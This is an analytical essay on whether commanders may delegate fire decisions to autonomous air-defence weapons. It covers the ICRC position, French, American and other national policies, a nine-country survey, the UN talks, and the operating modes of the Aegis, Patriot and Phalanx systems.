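Even in a trench occupied only by enemy soldiers, a weapon must spare those who are unconscious or trying to surrender. In 2015 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the problem of recognizing surrender a central objection to autonomous weapons. The ICRC adds that using swarms of weapons that cannot recognize it could amount to denying quarter, the prohibited practice of fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. A commander who decides in advance that enemy soldiers are lawful targets as a class cannot also decide in advance that a particular soldier will still be one when the weapon finds him.

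### Arguments for delegating

A commander has a duty to protect the people she sends into danger. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to make someone run a risk when a safer method would do a justified job as well and as justly. He was defending remotely piloted aircraft, but the principle also fits missile defence. By the earlier figures, an average of 4.7 missiles get through when a person approves each shot, and 2.3 when assignment is automatic. If approving each shot makes no bystander safer, the crew runs the extra risk without any benefit.

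Strawser's argument holds only if the faster method is as just as the slower one, and a method that endangers an airliner is not. The argument is also harder to apply to attacks on the ground, where remote control can keep soldiers out of danger while a person still picks the target. A ship's crew under missile attack can't protect itself with distance, because the missiles are aimed at the ship.

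Another argument for delegation, best known from the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that machines perform more steadily under stress. He argued that a robot has no need to save itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also doesn't get tired or angry. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) write in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that even drone pilots far from the battlefield suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes.

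In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still thinks that people should make the decision to kill in close ground combat, but he would use software to combine the sensor reports and point out contradictions.

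Ramos's case is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. A machine would not have been tired, but every report he had supported the same conclusion, and software given only those reports might have reached it too. One incident also can't show how often people and machines make mistakes in the same conditions. Comparing them requires tests, and the results could differ between a ridge in Afghanistan and a radar screen.

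Consistency also means that the same error can be repeated across a fleet. A tired officer on one ship may misjudge an airliner that a colleague on the next ship identifies correctly. If both ships run the same software with the same settings, and the airliner matches the software's threat profile, both will make the same mistake. A fleet can therefore make fewer errors on average but still be more likely to make several on the same day.

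The argument from a commander's prior decision is that a person has already decided by the time the machine fires, because the commander chose the mode, area, duration and targets. An officer who launches a homing torpedo likewise chooses to attack before the torpedo finds a ship. The ICRC accepts much of this. It maintains in its paper that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even when people describe machines as "deciding".

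The ICRC does not accept that advance instructions are enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after the order. A commander's decision covers only what she could foresee when she made it. She can test it by listing everything that could trigger the system while it is active and asking whether she would approve each shot. If the system is active for two minutes over an empty sea, the list is short and the answer is probably yes, but she can't complete the list for a patrol area that armed and unarmed people cross all day.

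### Arguments against

Opponents of delegation reply that a lawful attack requires judgement of the particular case. The ICRC argues that applying the definitions of combatant and military objective requires judgements about context and value, which nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. Ramos makes the same point with the example of a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier decides which is likely from the setting and the child's behaviour, rather than by comparing pixels with learned patterns as a computer does.

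The best reply is that some cases do not differ in any way that matters legally. If every object that meets a profile is an enemy missile, judging each one separately only adds delay. An officer with only 8 seconds per track may also give formal approval without exercising judgement. The disagreement is therefore about whether members of a class differ in ways the sensors can't detect. Such differences are rare among missiles but common among people. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. The concession on structured airspace is too generous, because air-defence crews have shot down airliners there.

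Some critics object to letting machines decide whom to kill on grounds of human dignity rather than accuracy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a person should take on the moral weight of each death, and the philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2012. The strongest version of the argument is that a machine would wrong the people it killed even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because nobody would have considered whether those people should die. L'Osservatorio reports that critics at an ICRC meeting on ethics raised the loss of human dignity, the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility.

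Defenders of delegation answer that war already kills people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench usually knows nothing about the soldiers in it. It is also hard to see how an airliner's passengers die with more dignity if an exhausted officer misidentifies their plane than if a machine does. Critics can reply that the gunner chose that trench at that moment, but that is a difference of degree. The dignity objection is strongest when a machine picks out individuals. It is weaker against automatic fire at a crewed aircraft, and it applies to firing at a missile only because the machine might fire at people by mistake.

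"Unpredictability" can refer to two different problems. An ICRC (2019) working paper addresses the user's uncertainty about the specific target and about the time and place of the strike. This uncertainty applies to every autonomous weapon, however simple. An officer who switches on the Phalanx may know its rules exactly and still not know what will fly into range.

The user also may not know how the weapon will respond to what it encounters. A workshop report from the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's Council of Delegates (2022) calls image-recognition software "brittle", and it can fail in unexpected ways outside the laboratory. An enemy can also deceive it. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user can't understand, predict or explain what it does, and compares using one to "blind firing". It is particularly worried about learning systems whose behaviour changes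 after activation, and about drone swarms that produce patterns nobody programmed.

People are unpredictable too, and commanders already rely on probabilities, such as the 0.7 chance that an interceptor hits. The ICRC doubts that a probability distribution would be enough for a commander to anticipate what a complex swarm will do. That seems too strict as a general rule. What the probability describes matters more. If an interceptor misses, the missile keeps coming and the crew may get another shot, but if a model labels an airliner as a missile, the system fires at the airliner. A commander could reasonably accept a low rate of misidentification if someone had measured it in similar conditions, but without that measurement the ICRC's objection stands.

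An automatic mode that a navy adopts for the rare saturation attack may become its normal way of working. A crew that expects an attack at any hour has a reason to leave the mode on, and once that is standard, the navy may stop paying for the extra officers needed to work without it. Writers on drone defence already suggest full autonomy for severe threats, and in high-intensity combat almost every threat can be called severe. The ICRC sees the limits weakening in practice as armed forces add AI to targeting, develop swarms and buy loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target.

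The history of mines supports this worry. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a 1996 revision added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could work. Most states still judged these rules too weak, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them.

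The same history also shows that a legal line between kinds of target can last. The states that gave up anti-personnel mines did not have to give up anti-vehicle mines. Ships have carried automatic guns for more than forty years, yet according to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons still have a supervisor who can intervene. The exception for missile defence stayed narrow for a long time, but partly because the technology was good for little else, which is no longer true.

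### The ICRC's position and defence against munitions

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

It would allow the rest with restrictions. The weapons could attack only military objectives by nature. Users would have to limit each weapon's operating time, area and number of engagements, and use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself. Governments are still negotiating over these proposals.

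An automatic gun defending a ship at sea falls within the permitted group. The ICRC counts such close-in weapons among existing autonomous weapons and lists enemy missiles among their usual targets. The commander's two-minute mode would probably comply if its limits excluded the airliner and she could stop it. Her limit on the number of shots would have to let the system fire all 18 interceptors, or the mode would not serve its purpose.

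The ICRC's position is much harder to apply to a battery that protects a city. Taken literally, the rule against use where civilians are present would forbid automatic fire over Kyiv or Tel Aviv, where interceptions save the most civilian lives. A government could close the airspace to civilian flights, much as armies put up barriers to keep people away from other autonomous weapons, but falling wreckage could still hit people living below. A sensible rule would weigh that danger against the danger of letting the missile through. The ICRC's wording leaves little room for this comparison, and a treaty that adopted it would need to allow it.

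Weapons that use machine learning are also hard to classify. In explaining the ban on unpredictable weapons, the ICRC stresses systems that keep changing after activation, but its final list of likely examples includes any weapons that "incorporate machine learning". A model that engineers trained, tested and then froze does not change during an attack, though it can still fail on an unfamiliar input. Under the broader reading, a navy that added such a model to an air-defence gun to tell missiles from aircraft might turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one, even if the gun then made fewer mistakes. The narrower reading, which covers only systems that keep changing, fits the ICRC's reasoning better, provided that the commander has good test results.

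A ban on autonomous attacks against people but not objects still allows people to be killed. The prohibition in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* covers force "against persons directly as opposed to against objects". Warships, tanks and fighter jets are objects, so an autonomous weapon could attack them within the ICRC's restrictions and kill their crews. Like soldiers in a trench, those crews can be wounded or want to surrender. The distinction has some practical justification, since a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant. But the ICRC's approval of a class of target should reassure a commander less when the target has a crew than when it is a missile.

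### Public support in nine countries

The laws of war also appeal to "the dictates of public conscience" in the Martens Clause, which opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some evidence of what the public thinks. For the study, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. It set quotas for age, gender and region so that each sample resembled the country's internet users.

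Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, did not involve lethal force, and the other three did. Each group ranged from AI that gives advice to AI that acts without a person. The most automated lethal use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". In a separate question, respondents indicated how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

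| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI system destroys enemy units by itself | Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
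| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The system that fires by itself had the least support in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points in the United Kingdom and the United States.

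The last two columns are hard to reconcile. On average, people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions without human control, yet most samples rated a machine that does so slightly above neutral. The wording may explain part of the gap, since one question mentions life and death and the other mentions a "defence system" and "enemy units".

The averages probably overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. In France, 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the automatic system. If the other 326 had rated it 3 on average, the French average would have been 3.96 instead of 4.42.

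In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted lower support for the system that fires by itself. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expect adversaries to use it. A survey taken at one time can't show that any of these attitudes causes another, and small differences between countries may come from translation or from how people use the scale.

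For a commander, the survey's main limitation is that "enemy units" could mean missiles, aircraft or soldiers. The survey also left out Ukraine, Israel and Russia, where people have lived with missile and drone attacks. The results show that the public in the nine countries surveyed does not reject military AI as a whole and is more uneasy when nobody supervises lethal force. They don't show whether the same people would accept an automatic gun that fires only at missiles, or how many would change their minds after such a gun shot down an airliner.

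## What national and international rules let a commander delegate

The law of armed conflict allows a commander to let her system fire at missiles by itself, but her own government may restrict her further. National policy determines which automatic weapons a navy may buy, who may switch them on and whose agreement that person needs. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a crew when it may fire, follow from these policies. Outsiders can read the policies, but governments keep most rules of engagement secret.

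### The French distinction between SALA and SALIA

France has written fairly openly about automation in saturation attacks. Most of the detail comes from its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises political and military leaders on new weapons and new forms of war. The minister of the armed forces appoints its 18 members, who include generals, engineers, doctors and academics.

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (29 April 2021) accepts one class of lethal weapon and rejects another, the fully autonomous lethal weapon system (SALA). A SALA can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people first set, and can produce a decision to act without command assessing the situation. The committee opposes using, making or exporting such weapons.

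The committee accepts the SALIA, a lethal weapon system that integrates autonomy but stays under human control. Command may assign it tasks that involve decisions, such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, but must first assess the situation and take responsibility. Each task must be limited in time and space. The weapon also needs safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting on it.

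Under these definitions, the warship's automatic mode is a SALIA, not a SALA, although it is an autonomous weapon system in the ordinary sense. A Phalanx that follows fixed rules is not a SALA either. France's refusal therefore excludes much less than "fully autonomous" suggests. Even a weapon that learns during a mission is not necessarily a SALA. The committee asks the armed forces to define when such learning is allowed, whereas the ICRC would prohibit weapons that their users cannot predict.

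Some of the committee's reasons for rejecting SALA would apply even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. The French constitution requires that the state have free use of its armed forces, and a weapon that rewrote its own rules would reduce that freedom. It would also break the chain of command. The committee adds that such weapons would offend the dignity of French soldiers, a separate concern from the dignity of the people the weapons kill. Better software might resolve only the committee's remaining objection, that nobody could be sure a SALA would respect the law.

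The members expected SALIA to speed up operations, improve precision and protect soldiers. They also saw a danger that forces would use them systematically and excessively because they put fewer of their own people at risk. Their recommendations for using SALIA are strict:

- Command must set a framework for each mission, with an objective, limits of time and area, constraints and rules of engagement.
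- The weapon may never operate without a framework or depart from it without the chain of command.
- However urgent the situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly approve any new framework.
- Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel it while it is under way.
- One SALIA may not give another a mission beyond the original framework without that approval.

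These recommendations would matter to the commander if the attack changed. Suppose her automatic mode covers low, fast tracks on two bearings, and six more missiles appear on a third. Firing at them automatically requires a new framework. If her superiors have delegated that authority to her, she can approve the framework in a few seconds. If an admiral has kept the authority, a 30-second radio call leaves her 40 of the 70 seconds she has for decisions, enough to approve five shots by hand. A framework that covers every bearing from the start avoids the call, but she then has to know what is flying on all of them.

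Besides the crew's good conduct, the committee wants technical or organisational guarantees that a SALIA cannot become a SALA, including an emergency shut-off where that is useful. It also says that command may always order a change of mission, but that changing the conditions for which engineers have qualified the weapon requires a technical and operational process. The commander may therefore use an approved mode on a new bearing if her orders allow it, but she may not use it over land, even in an emergency, if nobody has tested it there.

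### The committee's advice on saturation attacks

The committee returned to the subject in *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), which also covers the decision-support systems it had left out in 2021. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, dates this opinion to 14 January 2025. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°AE1*, give 12 February 2025 and say it came out after the AI summit in Paris that month. The committee probably adopted the text in January and published it in February.

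The committee observes in paragraph 56 that the surroundings and intensity of a conflict influence how much command delegates, and that this changes over time. In paragraph 57 it writes that decision-support software must be robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when quick decisions are necessary and the person in charge is overloaded. In paragraph 58 it writes that forces must be able to automate tasks so that they can still act with the necessary speed and mass during saturation attacks, when an adversary uses automated systems, and in high-intensity combat more broadly.

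Paragraph 58 calls for an ability without specifying which tasks to automate. A navy could satisfy it with software that ranks threats and assigns weapons while an officer approves each shot. A mode that fires by itself could also satisfy it, since the committee had accepted automatic engagement in 2021.

Principles 8 and 9 deal with who decides. Under Principle 8, the human decision depends on its context, such as whether the surroundings are hostile, and is subordinate to the assessment of the situation, which command is responsible for making at the strategic, operational or tactical level. Principle 9 applies subsidiarity, which means that a decision belongs at the level that can judge the situation properly and in time. Whoever decides must report to the higher authority. So when a ship has only a minute or two to react, its commander should normally make the choice.

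Recommendation 6 makes the same idea a requirement for equipment. Because the acceptable level of automation varies with the circumstances, AI must, where appropriate, let command and its delegates change the level for certain functions, which is called adjustable autonomy. Including delegates matters on a ship because the commander may be asleep or wounded when the missiles appear, and her deputy then needs the authority to change the level.

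Other parts of the opinion limit what this flexibility can justify. Where AI supplies the elements of a decision, a person must still weigh the risk and accept or refuse it. Operators and commanders must be free to reject the software's proposal, and if in doubt they should check it when they can. An overloaded officer who receives a "reflex solution" has no time to do so, which means people must check the system before the battle. Principle 7 requires this by limiting each system to defined uses for which people have tested and validated it.

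Saintoul, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, and his colleagues see Recommendation 6 as a retreat. They argue that France had said it would never accept total autonomy in weapons, but the committee does not expressly rule it out in it. They credit the observation to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations.

The committee presents its AI opinion as a sequel to its 2021 opinion. It repeats that there are no exceptions to human responsibility and withdraws nothing it had said about lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA). But the 2021 opinion required explicit approval of a new framework, however urgent the situation, while Principle 9 of the AI opinion requires only that a report accompany the decision. An officer who had read only the AI opinion could conclude that she may widen the operating mode first and report afterwards.

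French legislators also disagree about what a SALIA may do. The Sénat understands a SALIA to have a person "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Pribetich's report for the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026), describes SALIA as weapons for which a human still makes the final decision to engage. The ship may fire by itself at all twelve missiles on the Sénat's reading, but on Pribetich's the commander may have to approve each shot, and by the earlier calculation she would reach only eight. The committee's definition supports the Sénat's reading because it includes engagement among the tasks that command may assign.

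Pribetich has a more serious objection to the whole distinction. He argues that if the law sets a threshold, states will build weapons just below it and keep the ability to switch them quickly to more autonomy in wartime. He compares this, with some reservations, to nuclear thresholds. Recommendation 6 proposes such a switch. This is a real problem for any treaty, because an inspector who examined the ship in peacetime could not tell which mode its crew would choose in war.

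For air defence, though, removing the switch would be worse, because the navy would have to choose between a system that always waits for approval and one that always fires by itself. Pribetich's objection is a better argument for controlling who may raise the level of autonomy and recording every change than for banning adjustable autonomy.

### What the French government has adopted

The committee's opinions are advisory. The government had renounced SALA before the 2021 opinion. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, promised that "Terminator" would not march in the 14 July parade. When the opinion came out, the ministry said it would study the text, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. The ministry also condemned weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set, a description close to the committee's definition of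 a SALA.

The government later adopted the substance of Recommendation 6. In its *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a 2025 submission to the UN, France told other states that AI must, where appropriate, let command and its delegates vary the level of autonomy of certain functions. The wording is almost identical to the committee's, with "autonomy" in place of "automation". France also repeated that a conflict's intensity affects delegation, but left out the passage on saturation attacks. The submission is a policy statement, not an order to a ship, and doesn't specify which functions a captain may automate.

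France's stated standard is "appropriate human control", which it considers more workable than the "meaningful human control" that many participants in international talks prefer. In its UN submission, France says an operator or commander must be able to judge whether a system's results are correct and consistent with orders. One person can hardly do this for each of twelve shots in a minute. In a saturation attack, the standard makes more sense if that person judges the choice of mode and the few tracks that look unusual.

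France also promises not to leave a life-or-death decision to a weapon operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It made this promise in a declaration that it says 28 countries supported. An automatic mode under an officer's supervision is compatible with the promise.

The French Senate's rapporteurs recommend that France develop ever more autonomous defensive systems, especially against drones, without adding rules that would put it behind its competitors. They argue that combat between drones no longer directly raises the issue of using lethal force against people. This argument fails if the system mistakes a light aircraft for a drone.

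### Directive 3000.09

American policy focuses on how weapons are designed, before they reach the commander. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets no fixed level of human judgement. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. The standard therefore doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch on an automatic mode, provided she understands what it will do.

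Most proposed autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Among other things, they examine whether the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and whether it will stop or request instructions if it can't. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

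One exemption from senior review closely fits the warship's situation. It applies to supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It covers the defence of crewed platforms, such as ships, and of installations with people in them. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. "Supervised" means that an operator can intervene and end engagements before they cause unacceptable damage.

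The exemption removes a step in buying and fielding the weapon, but the commander's permission to fire comes from her engagement authority and rules of engagement. The weapon must still pass testing and legal review. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off, so that she can use the weapon properly.

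"Local defence" most clearly covers a ship protecting itself, and less clearly covers a battery protecting a whole city. It doesn't cover an attack on distant launchers, however urgently the defender needs to destroy them.

The limit to materiel targets is less clear. In the 2012 edition, the Pentagon excluded selecting humans as targets, but a bomber is equipment with people inside. An official could argue that automatic fire at an attacking bomber falls within this limit. The ICRC's distinction between people and objects raises the same difficulty for warships and tanks.

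The most demanding check in the American system is a senior review years before the battle, whereas the French committee's is command's approval of each mission's framework. The American review takes no time away from a crew under attack, but reviewers in Washington cannot know that an airliner will leave late on a particular afternoon. The person giving the French approval may know, but getting it takes seconds longer if that person is not on the ship. A navy could combine the two by testing each mode beforehand and letting the ship's commander approve changes within the tested limits.

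The Sénat found in 2026 that the United States had reaffirmed human supervision of decisions to use force while speeding up production of autonomous systems through programmes such as Replicator. The two policies are compatible because a supervisor who can stop a weapon satisfies the US directive even if she does not approve each engagement.

### Britain, NATO, Ukraine, Israel and China

Britain uses a similarly flexible phrase. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits people set on the system beforehand. Setting those limits could therefore be enough to let the commander use the automatic mode without a veto window. Press reports in mid-2026 described a review of the requirement for human involvement in targeting, so the 2022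 policy may change.

NATO lets each member decide what its commanders may delegate. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles are too general to determine whether an officer may use an automatic mode. Two allied ships in the same formation could run the same software under different national orders, so the officer who coordinates the formation's fire needs to know which ship must wait for approval.

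Ukraine has endorsed a 2023 American-led political declaration on the military use of AI. The declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and sets no rule for a saturation attack. More is publicly known about Ukraine's weapons than about the orders that govern them. All the policies discussed here seem to permit the "last mile" modules described earlier, because a pilot still chooses the target.

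Israel says that a person approves every lethal action resulting from Gospel. This assurance covers strikes that analysts prepare with decision support, but does not address who may put an air-defence battery in an automatic mode, where time pressure is much greater. According to the Sénat, Israel now draws on its experience with Iron Dome and the Harop loitering munition in its work on automating targeting and combining sensor data.

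In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China distinguished between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons, it said, may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

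The paper seems to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so adding an off switch would exempt it from the prohibition. The idea of a weapon that evolves beyond its limits resembles the French SALA. The French committee also sets out how command should control a permitted weapon on each mission, but the Chinese definition doesn't. The Sénat reports that China is investing heavily in military AI and testing swarms of aerial and naval drones.

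The table compares how far the published policies answer the commander's questions. It leaves out secret orders, which may be stricter.

| Source of the policy | Who may delegate | For which targets | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Command and its delegates, after assessing the situation | The ethics committee sets no limit by type of target | Legal review during the weapon's life; the committee also wants command to approve each new framework |
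| United States | Commanders with engagement authority, using approved weapons | Materiel targets in supervised local defence; others if senior officials approve the weapon | Testing and legal review; senior review unless exempt or waived |
| Britain | Commanders, with human involvement suited to the context | No general limit by type of target | Legal review of new weapons |
| NATO | Left to member states | Left to member states | National reviews, guided by common principles |
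| Ukraine | A responsible human chain of command | The 2023 declaration sets no limit by type of target | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses |
| Israel | A person approves lethal actions resulting from Gospel | Buildings and tunnels in that case | Approval of each strike in that case |
| China | A person must keep control and be able to suspend the weapon | No limit by type of target in the 2022 definition | Left to each state |

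Only the American policy eases its requirements for a particular type of target and type of attack, so it is the most useful of these policies for a navy that wants to buy an anti-missile gun. The French opinions are more useful for deciding who may change the gun's mode once the ship is at sea.

### The UN talks

An international treaty could replace some of these differences with a common rule. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. France helped put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013. The parties work by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. Russia, for one, opposes new binding rules.

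The UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. Whether states need an additional instrument is harder to settle. France has prioritized implementing existing law and wants the states that develop and use military AI to take part in any agreement. Their participation would make a treaty more useful, but it would also give the governments with the most to lose a say in how strict it is.

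A group of governmental experts has been drafting possible elements in a "rolling text", which it revises after each round of talks. In *Amendement N°AE18*, Pribetich (2026), a French deputy, changed his resolution to refer to the 5 June 2026 version instead of the 12 May 2025 version. The experts then agreed on elements for an instrument in September 2026.

The May 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon broadly, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the rest. States could provide this control by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the scale of the operation.

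The warship's automatic gun falls under the May 2025 description, so its navy would have to show that the operating limits were adequate. If the final instrument covered only weapons that rewrite their own rules, it would exclude the gun and nearly everything else now in service. States may find it easier to agree on a total ban with such a narrow definition, but the ban would do little about automatic fire in air defence. A broad definition with workable limits would help the commander more, because she needs a rule for a weapon her ship carries.

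In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument, A News reports. The experts must also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given the experts a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a resolution of the General Assembly's First Committee.

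The experts therefore have until 2028 to finish a text that may be only political guidance. A binding protocol would take effect later, because it would apply only to states that accepted it after its adoption. Until then, existing law and her own government's orders limit what a commander facing a saturation attack may delegate.

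## Setting the mode and the limits of an air-defence system

A government's rules on delegation take effect through the weapon's settings. A commander can change some settings with a key or a menu, and others are rules her crew entered weeks before the attack.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis is the combat system used on American cruisers and destroyers and by several allied navies. It connects the ship's radar, which can follow more than 100 targets at once, to its missiles and other weapons. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy command that builds and maintains ships, the system at its core reacts quickly and automatically, depending as little as possible on operators.

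Crews control this automation largely through "doctrine statements", which on an Aegis ship are if-then rules that an operator enters at a console. Doctrine in its usual sense means a force's published principles. Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019) lists what the rules' conditions can cover: a track's range, bearing and height, its course and speed, its identity, its reply to the coded radio query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, describes such rules as a way to adjust and select the combat system's automatic reactions.

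Suppose a crew enters these two rules:

- If an air track is below 50 m, faster than 200 m/s, closing on the ship and gives no friendly reply, label it hostile.
- If a hostile air track comes within 20 km, engage it.

Each statement looks reasonable alone, but together they would make the ship fire at a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder. Montgomery, a US Navy commander who interviewed Aegis operators, found that they distrusted automatic engagement partly because crews did not understand how the statements interact. The operators also knew that a radar near a coast or in turbulent air can show false contacts and miss real ones.

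A crew writes its statements before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons it may meet, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. If the statements allow it, Aegis can go from detection to launch without human input. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer listed four Aegis modes. In "semi-automatic", people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out. In "automatic", the system keeps the operators informed but works without them. In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

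The US Navy rarely uses this freedom. Montgomery reports that crews write the statements so that the sequence stops before firing, and that a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers even if the software sends a firing command. The captain may delegate some decisions to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat information centre, but the Navy expects the captain to decide whether to fire.

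Montgomery considers this practice dangerous against supersonic missiles. She opens with an imagined attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer set to require permission has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. The scenario shows how this setting could endanger a ship, but not how likely such an attack is or how often a ship in automatic mode would fire at the wrong thing. The radar's error rate would help in estimating how often that would happen, but it is classified.

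### Patriot, Phalanx and an upgraded Crotale

The US Army's Patriot missile battery has separate mode settings for identification and engagement. According to a field manual (U.S. Army, 2016), identification can be automatic or manual, and engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic. A crew can therefore identify tracks itself and let the battery fire automatically, or accept the software's identifications and approve each shot.

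According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them and shows the operators the result. Depending on the mode, it then either waits for the command to engage or engages by itself, though the operator can override any automatic decision. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first arrangement "management by consent" and the second "management by exception". The crew selects the mode at its consoles, under orders from its battalion.

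During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews used the automatic mode, which suited the heavy missile attacks the Army expected. In the first 30 days, according to an official review cited by Montgomery, crews engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. After Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, American commanders told crews to stop using the fully automatic modes. But requiring approval for every shot is a drawback against ballistic missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, argued in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. A battery that faces both aircraft and ballistic missiles would do better with different settings for each.

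Montgomery attributes the contrast between the services to their missions. A Patriot crew, often junior, defended a small area against a known type of missile. An Aegis ship faces many kinds of threat from every direction, and a mistaken shot could start an international crisis. She thinks the Navy asks too much of its captains. But the Army's experience in Iraq is a good reason for the Navy's caution, since the threat there was well known and the mode still did not suit the crowded airspace.

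In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun searches for targets, tracks them, selects one and fires by itself within set parameters. The crew switches this mode on, and a supervisor can stop the gun. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that people acquired every target except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx, and that a human had to authorise the release of weapons even with those systems.

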